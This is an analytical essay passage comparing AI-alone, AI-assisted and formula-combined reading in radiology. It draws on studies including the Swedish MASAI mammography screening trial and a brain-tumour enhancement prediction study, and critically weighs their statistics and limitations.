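The best argument for assisted reading is that an AI working alone may fail in ways that nobody notices. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, cite a review of 535 studies of deep learning in radiology. In the studies that allowed a comparison, performance fell by an average of 6%, and by as much as 44%, on data from outside the original source. A delegation rule that works well at one hospital could therefore send the wrong cases to the AI at another. A radiologist who sees every scan has a chance of spotting the problem. Her habit of giving the AI too little weight lowers accuracy when the AI is good, but it would also limit the damage if the AI began to fail.

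A radiologist may also see things the AI was never trained to look for. CheXpert, for example, assesses only fourteen findings. If the AI rules out airspace opacity on an X-ray and nobody else looks at the image, a broken rib may go unreported.

Radiologists might also learn to use advice better. The delegation analysis treats their mistakes as fixed, but the radiologists who made them had used the system for a few hours at most. If training or experience corrected these mistakes, the same analysis would favour assisted reading in many more cases.

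Radiologists seem to gain from AI in most studies. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed 21 of them and found that assistance improved readers' performance more consistently than AI alone outperformed people, particularly for less experienced readers. They also cite a meta-analysis of reader studies in cancer imaging in which AI raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. But 18 of the 21 studies were retrospective, none measured patient outcomes, and half of the studies in the meta-analysis raised concerns about bias, which weakens this evidence. Comparing radiologists with and without AI also doesn't show whether they add anything to the AI. So the evidence favoring assisted reading over unaided reading is clearer than the evidence favoring it over delegation.

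### Showing the advice only when it should help

Where the law or the hospital requires a radiologist to read every scan, a more modest option is to choose the cases in which she sees the AI's advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out the best rule for doing this. They define the value of a piece of information as the amount by which showing it reduces the person's expected error. The value can be negative. The best rule is to show the information whenever its value is positive, starting with the highest-value cases if there is a limit on how often it can be shown.

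In an invented example, scans fall into two equally large groups. AI advice reduces radiologists' error rate from 10% to 6% on the first group but raises it from 5% to 8% on the second. Across all scans, the error rate is 7.5% if radiologists never see the advice, 7% if they always see it, and 5.5% if they see it only for the first group.

Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case for the first time both with and without the advice, so Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the value of showing the information from cases that two people have judged, one with it and one without. They prove that a rule based on poor estimates can do worse than never showing the information, though only by a limited amount. In two experiments with people, the learned rule sometimes beat letting participants choose when to see the information, but the advantage varied between tasks. People seemed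 less inclined to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had asked for. The study's real data sets include photographs of objects and emails that might be fraudulent, so it is unclear how radiologists would respond.

For chest X-rays, the experiment with 227 radiologists suggests a simple version of the rule, showing the AI's prediction only when it is below 20%. But radiologists would soon realise that a missing prediction means 20% or more. Hiding the prediction would then work like a vague warning, and the harm from uncertain predictions might return.

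The method in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) allows for this kind of response, including people who change their expectations or put in less effort because of the policy. It estimates the best policy from how people's decisions respond to AI predictions, without assuming a particular theory of how people reason. In a test on online fact-checking, the best policy left the AI to handle the claims where its confidence was high and gave people the rest along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added very little. Fact-checking is different enough from radiology that this result is only suggestive.

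### A policy tested on radiologists' readings

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* goes further than a rule based on the AI's prediction alone, because its policy also uses the X-ray. "Impressionable" means that people's answers depend on the advice they see. The researchers train one model to predict how each option would turn out for each X-ray. A hospital can then enter its own figure for the cost of a radiologist's time and get a new policy without retraining the model. This would be useful on a night shift, for example, when radiologists are scarce.

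They trained the model on 259 of the experiment's X-rays and tested it on the other 65. The score is 1 minus the deviation from the expert panel's answer, so higher is better. The table shows the scores if radiologists' time costs nothing.

| | AI alone | Assisted reading for every X-ray | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

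The paper reports that the policy scored 0.025 higher overall than assisted reading, the best single option for both findings together. But for cardiomediastinal abnormality, the policy sent 78.5% of cases to a radiologist and scored no better than the AI alone. The real improvement is for airspace opacity, and some of it may be due to chance because there were only 65 test X-rays.

With a penalty of 0.02 points per reading, the policy uses a radiologist for 53.8% of the airspace opacity cases and 1.5% of the cardiomediastinal cases. With a penalty of 0.10 points or more, it uses the AI for every case.

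With free readings, the policy in *OmniMechanism Design* gives radiologists 93.8% of the airspace opacity cases, while Agarwal and colleagues' policy never gives them more than 51%. Both use data from the same experiment, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they score answers. Agarwal and colleagues count wrong decisions. *OmniMechanism Design* scores deviation, so an AI whose probabilities are too high for healthy patients loses points even if nobody would act on those probabilities. CheXpert may have had this fault. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as an error before it divides the cases.

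### The Swedish screening trial

A large randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested a form of delegation. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other arm, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also supported the radiologists as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so MASAI tested sorting and assisted reading together.

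The trial's researchers have published three main analyses. The first was an interim safety check on 80,033 women. The second, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), reported on the cancers found. The third, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), looked at interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, so a method that overlooks more cancers should lead to more interval cancers.

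| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, 2025 analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the interim difference in cancers found just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The trial's researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not fallen. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. By the second analysis, radiologists in the AI arm had found 29% more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, puts the reduction in radiologists' reading workload at 44%. Since every mammogram still had at least one reader,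 this implies that only about 12% had two.

The trial tested for non-inferiority and found that AI-supported reading was not worse for interval cancers by more than a set margin. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomised 105,934 women, half to each arm, so the rates in the table amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of about eleven cases could easily be due to chance, and the position paper calls it nonsignificant. The AI arm also had 27% fewer invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive types, which would matter more to patients if the difference held up.

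The rise in sensitivity is better supported, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Had the interval cancer rate stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. The AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them sooner may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The position paper argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Cancers that would never have caused harm could also be small and confined to the breast, so only longer follow-up can settle the question.

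The trial gives some reassurance about automation bias. In the British experiment, readers missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them. If this had happened on a large scale in Sweden and nothing had offset it, interval cancers should have risen. The trial can't show whether the harm was absent or whether better detection elsewhere outweighed it.

### Why the trial doesn't test the team against the AI

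In MASAI, AI-supported reading was better than standard care on several measures, no worse on others, and took much less work. The comparison was stricter than in most reader studies because standard care used two radiologists rather than one. But the trial can't test for complementarity, because it had no arm in which the AI decided alone. Nobody knows how many cancers the AI would have found alone in these women if it had recalled as few healthy women as the AI-supported radiologists did.

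Earlier work suggests the comparison could have been close. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports on another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, in which AI alone and AI with one radiologist each did about as well as two radiologists. The two studies used different designs, so this doesn't show that AI alone would have matched the AI arm of MASAI.

The trial also can't show which part of the arrangement helped. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software marked suspicious areas, because a score of 10 made them look harder, or because the second reader spent time on the mammograms that needed it. Separating these effects would require an arm in which the AI sorted the mammograms but the radiologists never saw its scores or marks.

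Some researchers want to take sorting further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary, describes a study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The study found that using the AI's scores to decide which mammograms radiologists read could cut reading by about 70% while missing only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, so cutting reading by more than half would leave some mammograms unread by anyone. The study used past cases, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they read only the suspicious ones.

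Any rule based on a score also depends on the version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the software, which was used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader even if the rule stays the same.

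### Combining the opinions with a formula

Delegation usually uses only one opinion per case, whereas a formula can combine both. Agarwal and colleagues' simple formula, which had an AUC of 0.88, combined the AI's predictions with readings that the radiologists had made without seeing them. With a formula, the radiologist only has to read the scan, and past cases with known answers can show how much weight to give her opinion relative to the AI's.

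The simplest rules count votes. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If either of them or the AI flagged it, the case went to a meeting where radiologists made the final decision. The three readers together did better than the usual two. Under such a rule, a radiologist won't drop a correct suspicion because another reader disagrees, at least until the meeting. But the rule would send too many healthy women for tests if nobody reviewed the flags. Three independent readers who each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women would together flag about 14% of them.

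A more complex formula gives each opinion a weight. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) tried one in both directions in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*. They gave radiologists the AI's prediction, as most studies do, and also gave the AI model the radiologists' answers, which most systems have no way to do.

The task was to predict, using only MRI scans taken before an injection of gadolinium contrast agent, whether a brain tumour would "enhance", or light up, on a scan taken after it. A reliable prediction could spare some patients the injection, such as those with kidney failure or an allergy to the agent. Every patient had also had the scan with contrast, so the correct answer was known. Radiologists find this prediction hard and don't normally have to make it with such certainty.

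Eleven consultant radiologists from London hospitals, with 5 to 20 years' experience, each read 100 cases, half of which had an enhancing tumour. For each case, they said whether there was one and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Within the same week, they read the cases again with the model's prediction.

Ruffle and colleagues combined the two opinions with a formula that gave the radiologist's answer a weight between 0.1 and 0.8. They could also apply the formula only to cases in which the model was uncertain. They chose these settings on some of the cases and measured the results on others, so that overfitting to the first set would not inflate the results.

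| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.729 | 79.8% | 51.5% |
| Radiologists with the model's prediction | 0.837 | 89.3% | 56.7% |
| Model alone | 0.908 | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| Model with the radiologists' answers | 0.914 | 91.0% | 77.9% |

The radiologists improved a lot with the model's help but still performed well below the model. The formula outperformed the model, with an AUC of 0.914 compared with 0.908.

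The gain is small, however. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.824 to 0.841, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.774 to 0.874 and 0.791 to 0.891) largely overlap. Over the 1,100 readings, the formula removed about 29 false alarms and added five or six missed tumours. The readings are not all independent, because they come from only 564 patients. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the unaided radiologists a balanced accuracy of 0.698, but their sensitivity and specificity average 0.657, a difference of 0.041, which is larger than the formula's gain of 0.017.

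Ruffle and colleagues also report that the radiologists' answers made the model's confidence more informative. Before, its confidence averaged 10.00 out of 10 for wrong predictions and 9.81 for correct ones. Afterwards, it averaged 6.67 and 8.44. A radiologist or hospital could use that difference to decide which predictions to check. But the paper also gives the model's overall average confidence before the change as 8.20, and an overall average can't be lower than the averages for both wrong and correct predictions. The figures must come from different cases or different scales, so it is hard to know how much the confidence improved.

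Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much of radiologists' time it takes. The formula requires an unaided reading, which took a radiologist about 46 seconds, for every case it applies to. If the hospital applies it only where the model is uncertain, radiologists can skip the other cases. This is delegation, except that the AI's opinion still counts on the cases that go to a radiologist.

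The study may also understate what a formula could do in ordinary care. The radiologists saw only the scans that the model saw, and a radiologist who also knows the patient's history might add more. On the other hand, a yes or no with a confidence rating contains very little information about why she disagrees with the model. If she has noticed that the patient moved during the scan, the formula still gives her doubt the same weight as any other doubt held with equal confidence.

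### How radiologists might respond to a formula

Researchers have mostly fitted these formulas to answers that radiologists gave without knowing how their answers would be used. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people might respond strategically to a new way of working, and radiologists who knew the formula could easily do so by adjusting their answers to change the combined result.

A hospital might use a formula that averages the radiologist's probability of cancer with the AI's, and order a follow-up if the result is above one third. If a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of cancer and the AI's figure is 10%, the average is 30%, which is too low for a follow-up. If she is worried about the patient, she can report 60% instead, which raises the average to 35%. She might be right about this patient. But if radiologists exaggerate regularly, the formula will give their answers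 more influence than it should. When the hospital refits the formula to the exaggerated answers, the weight on those answers will probably fall, and radiologists will have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

She can do this without seeing the AI's figure if she knows that the formula will dilute her opinion.

If the radiologist sees the AI's prediction before she answers, the formula may count the AI's evidence twice. For the first invented patient in the discussion of the updating model, the prediction should have lowered her estimate from 30% to 28%, but she raised it to 38%. If the formula then applies the correct adjustment to her 38%, the result is about 36%, which is above the threshold of one third, so the patient has a needless follow-up. A hospital that uses a formula therefore has to hide the AI's prediction until the radiologist has answered, or fit the formula to answers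 that radiologists gave after seeing the prediction.

A radiologist might also take less care if she knows that her answer will count for only a fifth of the result, because searching the scan for another minute may not seem worth the effort. The formula's weights are based on her being as careful as she was when the researchers collected the data.

A hospital could discourage exaggeration by judging radiologists on the accuracy of their own answers rather than on the formula's result. The bonus in the experiment with 227 radiologists rewarded accuracy this way. Judging them this way is harder in ordinary practice, because reports rarely contain a probability and many patients never have a test that shows whether the radiologist was right.
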